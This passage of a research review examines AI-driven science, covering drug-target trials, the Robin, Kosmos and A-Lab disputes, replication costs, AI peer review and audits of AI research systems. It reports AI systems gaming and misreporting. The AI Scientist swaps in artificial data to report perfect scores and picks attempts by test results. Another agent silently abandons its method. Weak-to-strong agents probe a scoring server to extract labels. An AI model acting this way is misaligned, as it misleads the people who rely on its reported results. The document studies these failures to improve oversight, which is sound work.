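Drugs against HDAC and BRD4 reduced the scarring at doses that didn't harm the cells. The DNMT1 drug didn't work and was toxic, and neither of Peltz's choices worked. Three drugs that the laboratory already knew to be effective also reduced scarring, so the organoid test could evidently detect an effective drug.

Two of the AI's three targets worked, and neither of the human's two did. The team tried three different BRD4 drugs and all of them worked, but this counts as only one correct guess about a target. If two of the five targets were bound to work, assigning three to the AI and two to the human at random would have given the AI both good ones 30 percent of the time. A laboratory would need to test about 80 targets from each source to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between a hit rate of 40 percent and one of 20 percent.

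Drugs against one of Peltz's targets had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models. Either the mouse results or the organoid results were misleading about that target, and only tests in patients could show which.

People also disagree about how new the AI's suggestions were. An outside scientist told New Scientist that the drugs were already well established as treatments for scarring, while Google DeepMind (2026) writes that only a handful of papers had linked one of them to liver fibrosis. Earlier papers make a suggestion less impressive but more likely to be right. DeepMind also reports that the HDAC drug, vorinostat, blocked 91 percent of a damage response that can drive scarring. This figure is based on how tightly the cells' DNA was packed, not on the amount of scar tissue.

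Google has used the same system to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Scientists reviewed the predictions and selected the candidates, so any hit rate reflects their judgment as much as the system's predictions.

### Robin and ripasudil

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin, a system that proposes experiments and also analyses their results. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms, and selected one that involves a layer of cells behind the retina. These cells keep the eye healthy by swallowing debris. Robin then listed 30 existing drugs that might make them swallow more.

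The researchers tested the top five candidates. One of these, Y-27632, blocks an enzyme called ROCK and had made such cells swallow more in an earlier study that Robin had found. Given the data from these tests, Robin suggested more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan prescribe for glaucoma.

According to Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold. A human who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The preprint gives the larger figure in the main text and the smaller one in brackets.

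The biology can't explain the gap, because both analyses used the same cells. The instrument records how brightly each cell glows after swallowing fluorescent beads, and the analyst must decide which signals come from single living cells and how bright a cell must be to count. These decisions can greatly change the ratio. If 40 percent of untreated cells and 70 percent of treated cells passed a lenient cut-off, the increase would be 1.75-fold. If only 2 percent and 15 percent passed a strict one, it would be 7.5-fold.

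Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells whose debris they clear away in the eye. The researchers used beads instead because they had them available, but a drug might affect the cells' uptake of the two differently.

The experiment compared cells treated with ripasudil to cells that received only the solvent. This shows whether ripasudil had an effect, but not whether Robin chose better than chance. If one in ten ordinary drugs raised bead uptake as much as ripasudil did, a researcher who tested 15 drugs at random would have a 79 percent chance of finding at least one. Including a dozen or so randomly chosen drugs in the same experiment would have given a rough estimate of how common such drugs are.

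According to the abstract, Robin "identified and validated" a promising candidate. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that ROCK blockers make these cells swallow more in a dish. That claim is fairly well supported, because the earlier study found the same effect in cells from human donors. The size of ripasudil's effect is much less certain, and it would take a clinical trial to show whether the drug improves anyone's sight.

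### Kosmos, statement by statement

Some of the same researchers went on to build Kosmos, which starts from a dataset and a broad question and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in its final reports cites a paper or a piece of analysis, so readers can trace any statement, though hardly anyone could check them all.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) asked outside scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports by the AI system Kosmos. The scientists didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They had to repeat the analysis in their own way or search the literature themselves, then mark each statement as supported or refuted.

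| Type of statement | Accurate | Number implied |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Report of what the literature contains | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The overall figure is inflated because most of the statements were of the easier kinds. Readers remember a report's interpretations, but the sample had only 19 of these, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent. The developers also chose the three reports, which they describe as representative.

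In one published example, Kosmos's calculations were correct, but its conclusion went beyond the data. Kosmos received measurements of small molecules in the brains of mice that researchers had cooled to protect them from injury. It concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and it ruled out that they were making new ones. But the measurements showed only how much of each molecule was present at one moment. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out new production would require measurements over time.

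The rest of that analysis agreed closely with an unpublished one by human scientists. Nine of the top fifteen molecules were the same, and the estimated changes were almost identical. This is a successful reproduction, but both analyses used the same 17 mice, so if something was wrong with the mice, both would be wrong.

The grading has the same limitation. If a scientist repeats one of Kosmos's analyses on the same dataset and gets the same number, Kosmos probably didn't make a mistake in its code, but the number may not hold for other mice or patients.

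### The A-Lab's new materials

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots mix and heat powders, measure the products with X-rays, and try a different recipe if the software classifies the attempt as a failure. In 2023 the lab's developers reported that in 17 days it had made 41 new materials out of 58 that computers had predicted to be stable. Within months, crystallographers objected that none of the materials was new.

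The argument is about how atoms are arranged. In a crystal of ordinary salt, potassium can replace some of the sodium. The result is a familiar mixture if the two kinds of atom share the same positions at random, but a different crystal if they alternate in a regular pattern. The databases that supplied the A-Lab's targets contain only ordered arrangements. X-rays passing through a powder produce a pattern of lines, and an ordered crystal often has extra lines that a disordered one lacks. When the atoms have similar numbers of electrons, though, the two patterns can be almost indistinguishable.

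In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed all the A-Lab's products, including two that had needed human help. They concluded that about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted materials. In other cases, the X-ray pattern fitted a mixture of known substances better than the target, or the software had identified the product correctly but someone had already reported it. They attribute these errors to the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns, which they consider unreliable, and to a habit of looking only for confirmation. The A-Lab's software checked whether the target could have produced the pattern, but not whether a known material could have, as a crystallographer would.

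The developers replied with a formal correction (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*). They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The title of Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, originally said "novel materials". The developers also analysed the patterns again by hand, and independent reviewers assessed this work. They withdrew one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40 successes, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, leaving 36 confirmed successes out of 57 targets.

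The two sides were partly answering different questions. The corrected count measures how many of its target materials the A-Lab made, and it includes partly disordered versions of them. The crystallographers were right about whether the materials were new to science, the question that drew so much attention to the result, and the correction doesn't really dispute this. Both sides also relied on the A-Lab's own X-ray patterns. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that future projects confirm their products with an independent type of measurement and count attempts, reported candidates and confirmed materials separately.

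### A test of 34 predicted compounds

In November 2026, a team at the University of Florida published the sort of test that was needed after the A-Lab dispute. For *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) picked 34 compounds from three public databases and tried to make each by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. The predicted structures came from quantum-mechanical calculations, not from an AI agent, but the A-Lab took its targets from one of the same databases. The team counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

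| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A structure that at least one database predicted to be stable | 6 |
| A less stable ordered structure | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another kind of mixed crystal | 1 |
| Several separate substances | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

Only three of the first six were new compounds. Two others were already known, and the sixth was a new composition of a known type. Three successes in 34 is 9 percent, but with so few tests, the true rate for compounds chosen this way could be from about 3 to 23 percent. A compound that doesn't form in an arc furnace might still form by a slower method, so the databases may be somewhat better than that rate suggests.

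Establishing that a compound was new proved difficult. The team had tried to screen out known compounds before starting, mainly by using the databases' own labels, but three of the 34 were already in the literature. One was in the standard reference collection of crystal structures, but a database had labelled it "theoretical".

Other groups have had very different results. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one team that made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted, all from a single well-understood chemical family, and another that tried 15 sulphides and selenides and made none. A third team made 7 of 16, but 6 of those 7 had already been reported. A success rate from one area of chemistry should therefore not be used to judge a prediction in another.

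The Florida results also suggest an easy way to drop bad candidates. An existing model estimates from a compound's formula alone how likely its atoms are to be disordered. Its estimates were between 18 and 20 percent for the three new compounds and above 50 percent for nine of the ten that came out disordered.

### Why ten repeats can be worth less than two

Robin can run its data-analysis agent ten times on the same data and combine the results into a consensus. This reduces the effect of the slightly different choices the agent makes each time. But all ten runs use the same model, instructions and cells. If the instructions lead the agent to set a cut-off in the wrong place, it will probably do so in most of the runs, and the consensus will be wrong even though most runs agree.

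Each kind of repeat can reveal some mistakes and will probably share others:

| Who repeats what | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it may share |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, on the same data | Random variation between runs | Bad instructions, the model's habits |
| Another analyst, on the same data | A wrong cut-off, a misread pattern | A contaminated sample |
| The same laboratory, with new samples | A fluke in one batch | Faulty equipment, unwritten habits |
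| Another laboratory, with the same method | Local faults | A method that measures the wrong thing |
| Another laboratory, with a different method | Most of the above | A false assumption that everyone makes |

Using a different AI model is safer than running the same one again, although models that share training data can share mistakes too.

Statisticians have a formula for how much a set of related measurements is worth. If *n* measurements are equally precise and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

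$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent measurements. The reason is that the variance of the average is σ²/*n* when the errors are unrelated, where σ² is the variance of one measurement, and (σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) when they are correlated. Setting this equal to σ²/*n*<sub>eff</sub> gives the formula.

With ten checks and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the effective number is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred checks with the same correlation count as only 1.98, and the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2, however many checks are added. With a correlation of 0.1, ten checks count as 5.3. A laboratory that already has ten similar checks would therefore gain far more from adding one that fails for different reasons than from adding ninety more similar ones.

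The correlation in the formula is between errors, not answers. Two excellent laboratories will agree nearly all the time because both are right, and this is no reason to discount their agreement. Estimating the correlation for AI models requires giving them questions with known answers and seeing how often they are wrong on the same questions. The formula is only a rough guide when the checks give a yes or no instead of a measurement.

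Shared errors matter most when few of the claims being tested are true. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1 percent, 8 true claims and about 50 false ones passed the first test, and a second, independent test raised the share of true claims to 72 percent. If the second test instead wrongly passes half of the false claims that the first test passed, about 25 false claims remain. Even if all 8 true claims pass again, only about a quarter of the claims that pass both tests are true.

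The best repeat is one that could easily have given a different result. For enterololin, three kinds of experiment pointed to the same target, and a mistake in one would have been unlikely to affect the others. For the same reason, the donor-cell study that preceded Robin is stronger evidence than ten more runs of Robin's software. The people repeating an experiment should not need it to succeed, and ideally shouldn't know which samples are the AI's candidates and which are controls.

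### What replication costs

Large replication projects give some idea of how often published findings fail a second test and how much work such testing takes. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies and reported in 2015 that about 36 percent of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97 percent of the originals.

Replication is much more expensive in laboratory biology. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. None of the 193 had a published description detailed enough to work from, so the team had to ask the original authors for help. For about a third of the experiments, the authors gave no useful help. The typical repeat took nearly four years, and each experiment cost around $50,000. Where the original paper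 had reported a positive effect, the median effect in the repeat was 85 percent smaller.

At $50,000 each, a laboratory would spend $750,000 to retest all 15 of Robin's tested candidates. Retesting only ripasudil, with photoreceptor fragments instead of beads and several randomly chosen drugs for comparison, would answer most of what people want to know.

AI agents could reduce the effort needed for the computational part of replication. Kosmos's analysis of the mouse brains shows that an agent can reach the same result as human scientists on data it has never seen, but Robin's analysis of ripasudil shows that an agent can also be far off. Formal trials in 2025 were discouraging. In OpenAI's PaperBench, agents had to rebuild 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best agent earned 21 percent of the marks. On three of the papers, doctoral students with 48 hours to work earned 41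 percent. In a trial in which 288 researchers tried to reproduce published social science, teams that left most of the work to an AI succeeded far less often than teams that did it themselves. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these results are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

Even a perfect agent could only reproduce the analysis. If the A-Lab's software misread an X-ray pattern, the agent would have caught the mistake, but it couldn't have measured the powder again. An agent that reruns another AI's work should be a different model with different instructions, and people should first test it on papers with known errors to see how many it finds.

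Independent replication also requires something to rerun. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI research systems, most of them for computer science. It found that 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to repeat a particular run.

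## Peer review and audits of research written by AI

A peer reviewer usually gets only a finished paper, which describes the question, the method and the results the author chose to report, sometimes with a link to the code. It doesn't show the runs the author threw away, the measures of success tried first, or the path through the code that produced a particular number. Reviewers of human work have the same problem, but an AI agent can try hundreds of analyses overnight and report only one that happened to look good.

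Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether AI research systems choose their results this way. They gave two systems a puzzle invented for the study, in which the task was to find the hidden rule that accepts some strings of coloured shapes and rejects others. For each project, they ranked five of a system's attempts from best to worst, then reversed the scores on the held-out data so that the attempt that had done best in development appeared to do worst in the final test. A careful researcher picks an attempt without looking at the final test, so the reversal should not affect the choice. One of the systems, The AI Scientist, picked the top-ranked attempt in 82 percent of trials before the reversal and 31.5 percent afterwards. It never picked the bottom-ranked attempt before the reversal, but did so in 49 percent of trials afterwards.

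In another experiment, the researchers secretly made 20 or 30 percent of the test answers wrong, so a legitimate score could hardly exceed 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist reported 100 percent in three of 20 runs. It had replaced the data with a smaller or artificial set rather than looking at the answers in advance, and its papers didn't always mention the replacement.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to find such flaws. With only the paper, it was right 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74 percent of the time, catching 78 percent of the flawed projects and wrongly flagging 30 percent of the sound ones. If one paper in ten had a flaw, only about 22 percent of the papers it flagged would be flawed, so a person would still have to check each one. The researchers had planted some of the flaws themselves, and flaws that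 arise naturally may be harder to find.

### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, proposes ideas, discards those that resemble existing papers, runs experiments and writes up the results. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team sent three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the higher-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, as planned.

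The workshop accepted 70 percent of its papers, so three average submissions would have had a 97 percent chance of at least one acceptance. Sakana's own researchers thought none of Sakana's three submissions was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32 percent.

People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, partly by checking whether the code correctly implemented the idea. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. But readers can't judge how far to trust the system's next paper without knowing how good the others would have been. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, does at least include all three submissions, with the team's comments on the science and the code.

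Sakana also built an automated reviewer, which combines five AI reviews into one decision. For papers from 2025, which it could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66 percent. This is the average of its success rates on papers that the conference accepted and on papers that it rejected. Human reviewers scored the same in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another major conference, but they made the opposite kind of mistake:

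| | Good papers rejected | Bad papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 52% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer | 17% | 52% |

"Good" here means only that the conference, or a second committee, accepted the paper. The difference between the human and automated reviewers matters when most submissions are bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are good. The human reviewers would accept 48 good papers and 153 bad ones, so 24 percent of the papers they accepted would be good. The automated reviewer would accept 83 good papers and 468 bad ones, so only 15 percent would be good. An AI reviewer's strictness can also vary a lot between versions. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an outside test of an earlier version, found that the reviewer rejected nine of ten human papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted.

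### A conference for AI authors

In October 2025, researchers at Stanford and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, a conference where AI models were the main authors and reviewed the papers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) each scored 253 papers on a scale of 1 to 6. Human experts, who didn't see the AI reviews, then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, and the organisers accepted 48.

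The models' scores were only moderately correlated, at 0.48 on average. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3 and Gemini's 4.2. GPT-5's scores differed from the human experts' by 0.9 points on average, and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini's review of one paper described it as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it included only the positive results. The experts read only papers that the models had rated favorably, so the comparison can't show how many of the other 174 were good.

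The AI reviewers were good at finding contradictions within a paper. For example, one found a value given as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. A separate program searched the web for every reference, and only 44 percent of the papers had all their references matched. Two papers included attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents take an idea all the way to a paper. Three failed, and the fourth produced one of the accepted papers. In one failed attempt, the agent was supposed to combine two published methods, but when the training run hit a time limit with 1 percent of the steps complete, it replaced the whole approach with a simpler one and described the change as more efficient. The agents also tended to declare success when an experiment had plainly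 failed. Trehan and Chopra stopped the three failed projects and toned down the surviving paper's claims during editing. Its reviewers saw a careful paper about a negative result and liked it. One AI reviewer gave it the top score and found no significant weaknesses, while the other reviewers listed several.

AI reviewers may also favour work like their own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that models preferred their own output to better human work. OpenAI's GPT models contributed to 62.5 percent of the papers accepted at Agents4Science. GPT-5 was the harshest reviewer there, but its average score isn't enough to tell whether it was more lenient with papers by other GPT models.

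### Papers about experiments that never happened

A made-up experiment can read exactly like a real one. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers with invented results, using several strategies to make unsupported claims look convincing. Three other OpenAI models then reviewed the papers. The researchers set the pass mark so that these reviewers would accept about 32 percent of real submissions to ICLR 2025, as the conference had. The reviewers accepted between 32 and 67 percent of the fabricated papers, depending on the strategy GPT-5 used. With a slightly lower pass mark, the highest rate was 82 percent.

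At least one reviewer raised a concern about integrity in roughly 31 to 52 percent of the papers, but a reviewer who did so often still gave the paper a score high enough for acceptance. Reviewers asked to look specifically for fabrication raised more warnings but also accepted more papers, 44 percent instead of 28. When models were asked only to separate fabricated papers from real ones, the one that caught the most fabrications (98 percent) also labeled 84 percent of the real papers as fabricated.

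All three reviewing models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. They also couldn't run code or search the literature. No human reviewers took part, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better, and there is some evidence that people miss fabrication too. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), at least 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 1 percent, cited sources that do not exist, even though three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Reviewers presumably don't look up references, although it takes only a minute, and they can't check an invented measurement that way.

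### Copied ideas

Reviewers also have to judge whether an idea is new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research proposals and papers written by AI, and told them to assume the ideas were copied and look for the sources. The experts found that 18 of the 50 either matched an earlier method step by step or borrowed heavily from a few earlier papers without credit. The earlier papers' authors confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24 percent of the 50. Three of the confirmed cases were among ten showcase papers by The AI Scientist.

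The wording was new, so programs that look for matching text were little help. The system that wrote most of the proposals also checked them for similarity to earlier papers, but discarded only about 1 percent. In an earlier study using the same method, experts who weren't looking for copying rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones.

The 24 percent is hard to interpret because the study had no human proposals for comparison. Experts looking for copying might find a fair amount in doctoral students' work too. But a student usually knows which papers an idea came from. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) explains that language models keep no record linking the text they generate to the documents behind it, so a model can repeat someone's idea without being able to name the source.

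A copied idea may still be true, and perhaps is more likely to be if the original worked. But if a model's paper restates a published hypothesis in new words and a scientist takes this as independent support, the scientist counts the same idea twice and becomes more confident without any new evidence.

### An audit of 75 papers

An auditor can compare a paper with its code, data and references, which a reviewer seldom does. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, did this for five AI research systems. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as sending data across cloud networks cheaply, which made 75 papers in all. The audit had four parts:

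1. Run the submitted program again and compare its score with the one in the paper.
2. Ask several language-model judges whether the program broke the rules of the task, for example by having the answers written into it.
3. Look up every reference in databases of publications.
4. Ask the judges whether the paper's method section describes what the program does.

People confirmed every problem flagged in the first three parts and a sample of the judgements in the fourth.

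| System | Scores confirmed | Rule-breaking programs | Invented references | Methods matching the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

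(For one problem the score depends on the speed of the computer, so the audit didn't compare those scores.)

The strangest paper, by AutoResearchClaw, reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The system had presented an internal quantity as the official score. The paper was otherwise consistent and even compared its result with a baseline on the same wrong scale, so a reader who didn't know the benchmark might not have noticed the error. In another AutoResearchClaw paper, the score was within 3 percent of what the program achieved, but the method section described a clever algorithm that appears nowhere in the code. One of The AI Scientist's papers reported a score of 25.39 for a program that scores 22.79. The higher score came from a different version of the program.

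Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, which did best of the five systems they audited. They designed it to link every claim to its evidence, then graded all five systems on whether claims had evidence. They also had to adapt the other systems to the five problems, and they attribute most of The AI Scientist's rule-breaking to a poor fit between its design and the tasks. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs failed when the auditors reran them because necessary files were missing. *AutoResearch* (2026) reports an audit by another system's makers in which their own system also did best, with 5 confirmed problems compared with 11 to 27 for its rivals.

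ScientistOne's clean record on rule-breaking is also slightly too favorable. In one task, programs by AI-Researcher, DeepScientist and ScientistOne used the same trick, rearranging a table in a way that the scoring program did not detect. Only AI-Researcher's program was flagged for it by a majority of the judges, so the table above counts the trick against that system alone. Meng and colleagues disclose this themselves.

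The results on references are more convincing, because anyone can check whether a reference exists. Systems that took their references from a database invented few or none, while DeepScientist, which relied on the model's memory, invented 21 percent of its references. The audit checked only whether each cited work exists, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

An audit like this is possible only if the system's makers release enough material. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 systems and found that code is far more often available than the records needed to repeat a run. Only 38 percent of the systems came with a description of any method for checking that an idea was new, though the survey's coders agreed less well on this point than on what had been released. Of the nine systems that could run a full cycle of research on their own, seven checked their claims only by mechanically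 rerunning their experiments, and an eighth relied on its makers' own assurances. Only the ninth, which predates language-model agents, had outside validation.

### What better records would catch

Full logs would have exposed many of the problems above. They would show which runs an agent discarded, when it swapped one dataset for another, and the time limit that led it to abandon its method. The logs should come from the computer that runs the experiments, because an agent that writes its own summary can leave things out, intentionally or not. But a log only records what happened. A complete log of the A-Lab's work would have included every misread X-ray pattern without identifying any as misread.

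An analysis plan fixed in advance would make it obvious when an agent changes its measure of success after seeing the results, but it can't correct a poor choice in the plan itself. Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory, the other system in their study, two equally good measures and told it to use them. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed one particular measure first, it reported only that measure. It made this choice while planning, so the finished paper would have matched its plan. A plan is also of little use if the agent has already tried the analysis on the same data before writing the plan, which is easy for an agent to do and hard to detect unless the logs cover that earlier work.

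Links from each claim to its raw output are best at catching invented numbers. ScientistOne attaches a line of its log to every number it reports, and a program checks that the two match. In its 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed, and most of the other 12 were false alarms. However, the check allows a difference of 5 percent, which is larger than many of the improvements reported in machine-learning papers. A number can also match its source and still be misleading. The AI Scientist's 25.39 was in its records, so a link to it would have passed a simple check, and someone had to notice that the number belonged to a different program.

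| Record | Problems it can reveal | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs | Discarded runs, swapped data, abandoned methods | Work done elsewhere, faulty measurements |
| Fixed analysis plan | Measures changed after the results | A bad plan, or one written after a secret trial |
| Links to raw output | Invented or miscopied numbers | Numbers from the wrong run, conclusions that go too far |
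| Code compared with the paper | Methods that nobody ran | Mistakes that are in both |

Overstated conclusions are probably the hardest errors to catch automatically. ScientistOne's weaker papers reported correct numbers but called results "near-optimal" without good grounds. Checking the logs can't settle whether such a description is fair.

### More papers than people can check

Checking papers takes time, and AI systems write them very quickly. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If each paper needed three reviews of three hours each, reviewing them all would take 900 hours.

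By early November 2026, ICLR 2027 had 40,458 papers under review, more than twice as many as the year before. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that the first round of reviews took 188 working years. They used the public scores to simulate the conference, treating a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers would agree on over many reviews. In their simulations, a paper in the top tenth had a 13 percent chance of rejection in 2023 and a 25 percent chance in 2027. Most of the latest year's decline in reliability came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser scoring scale, rather than from reviewers disagreeing more. They say their data can't show whether AI caused the jump in submissions.

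AI reviewers are an obvious way to cope. The conference AAAI-26 tried them on a large scale, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a cost of less than a dollar per paper. Survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several points, including technical accuracy. This is encouraging, but a survey can't show whether the AI reviewers would have caught a made-up experiment.

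Other responses limit how many papers people can submit. ICLR 2027 allowed each author at most 20 submissions. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, which posts papers without peer review, set a limit of two papers a month per submitter and called it a stopgap. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month. Such limits help by protecting the time of moderators and reviewers, but they don't restrict how many analyses are run. An agent can still run thousands and submit the two that look best.

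Disclosure rules don't test a claim either. Agents4Science required authors to state how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from the hypothesis to the writing. Papers for which AI did at least 95 percent of the work at every stage made up 23 percent of submissions and 15 percent of acceptances. Numbers like these could eventually help readers estimate how often such papers are right, but only if authors answer honestly. According to Bianchi and colleagues, journals and conferences prohibited AI co-authors in 2025, and researchers often hid how they used AI. Banning AI authors keeps a person responsible for every mistake. That person then has a reason to check the work, but the ban doesn't show that anyone checked it.

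Luo and colleagues recommend requiring logs and code to be submitted with AI-generated papers, which would at least give reviewers something to test. Agents4Science partly did this with a code audit, which Trehan and Chopra's paper passed. A conference could not audit 40,000 papers by hand, but it could audit 400 chosen at random and publish the share that failed. If 10 percent failed, the rate for the whole conference would be between about 7 and 13 percent, giving readers a base rate for the unaudited papers.

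## AI-driven alignment research when success can be measured

AI agents have also begun to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The agents propose ways to train or test a model, run the experiments and decide what to try next. AI companies want this mainly so that alignment research can keep up with their models' growing abilities. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that learning to build superintelligence safely could take a huge amount of difficult work, perhaps in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce.

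Some of this work closely resembles the antibiotic search, except that the test runs on a computer instead of in a laboratory. An agent proposes a training method, a computer applies it to a model, and a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers) measures how the model behaves afterwards. As long as the benchmark measures the right thing, nobody needs to know why the agent chose the method or why it works.

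### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of nine agents working on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and some of their feedback will be wrong in ways they don't notice. Researchers imitate this with two models. The weaker model labels training examples, often incorrectly, and the stronger one has to learn from the labels without picking up the mistakes.

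In the main task, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{teacher}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{teacher}}}.$$

Here *P* is performance on test questions, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent. A method that brings the student to 70 percent has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

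Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, which would be 64.6 percent in this example. The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked for five days (800 hours in total) and reached 0.97, or 79.4 percent, at a cost of about $18,000. The human score was fairly easy to beat because the researchers were tuning old methods, not inventing new ones, but the improvement is still very large.

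Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the agents did better when each was given a different and rather vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

People can still understand the agents' methods. For example, one method that scored 0.75 keeps only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit how the strong model groups them. Wen and colleagues understand and check such methods in far less time than they would need to invent them, though they expect this to change if agents optimise only for the score.

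### How the agents gamed the score

The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Some worked out the labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. With 1,000 test questions in the example above, one more correct answer would raise the PGR by 0.005, a small change but easy to see in an exact score. Adding a little random noise to the returned score, as the Thresholdout program does, would make this much harder.

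Other agents trained the same model many times with different random starting values, kept the version that happened to do best, and used it to train the next one. On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, or grouped the solutions by the AI model that wrote them and learned which model made more mistakes.

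None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. A limit on submissions helped only if it was extremely tight, about ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating.

Testing on unfamiliar data doesn't reliably catch this kind of cheating either. If the most common answer is usually correct on new maths problems too, the shortcut will pass a test on them. Wen and colleagues found that methods relying on such patterns did well even on the harder, held-out maths and coding questions.

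### Other tasks and a larger model

The researchers then applied two of the best methods from the chat task to maths and coding, where they could adjust only the settings. The first method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. It relies heavily on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code, so someone who understood the method could have predicted this failure.

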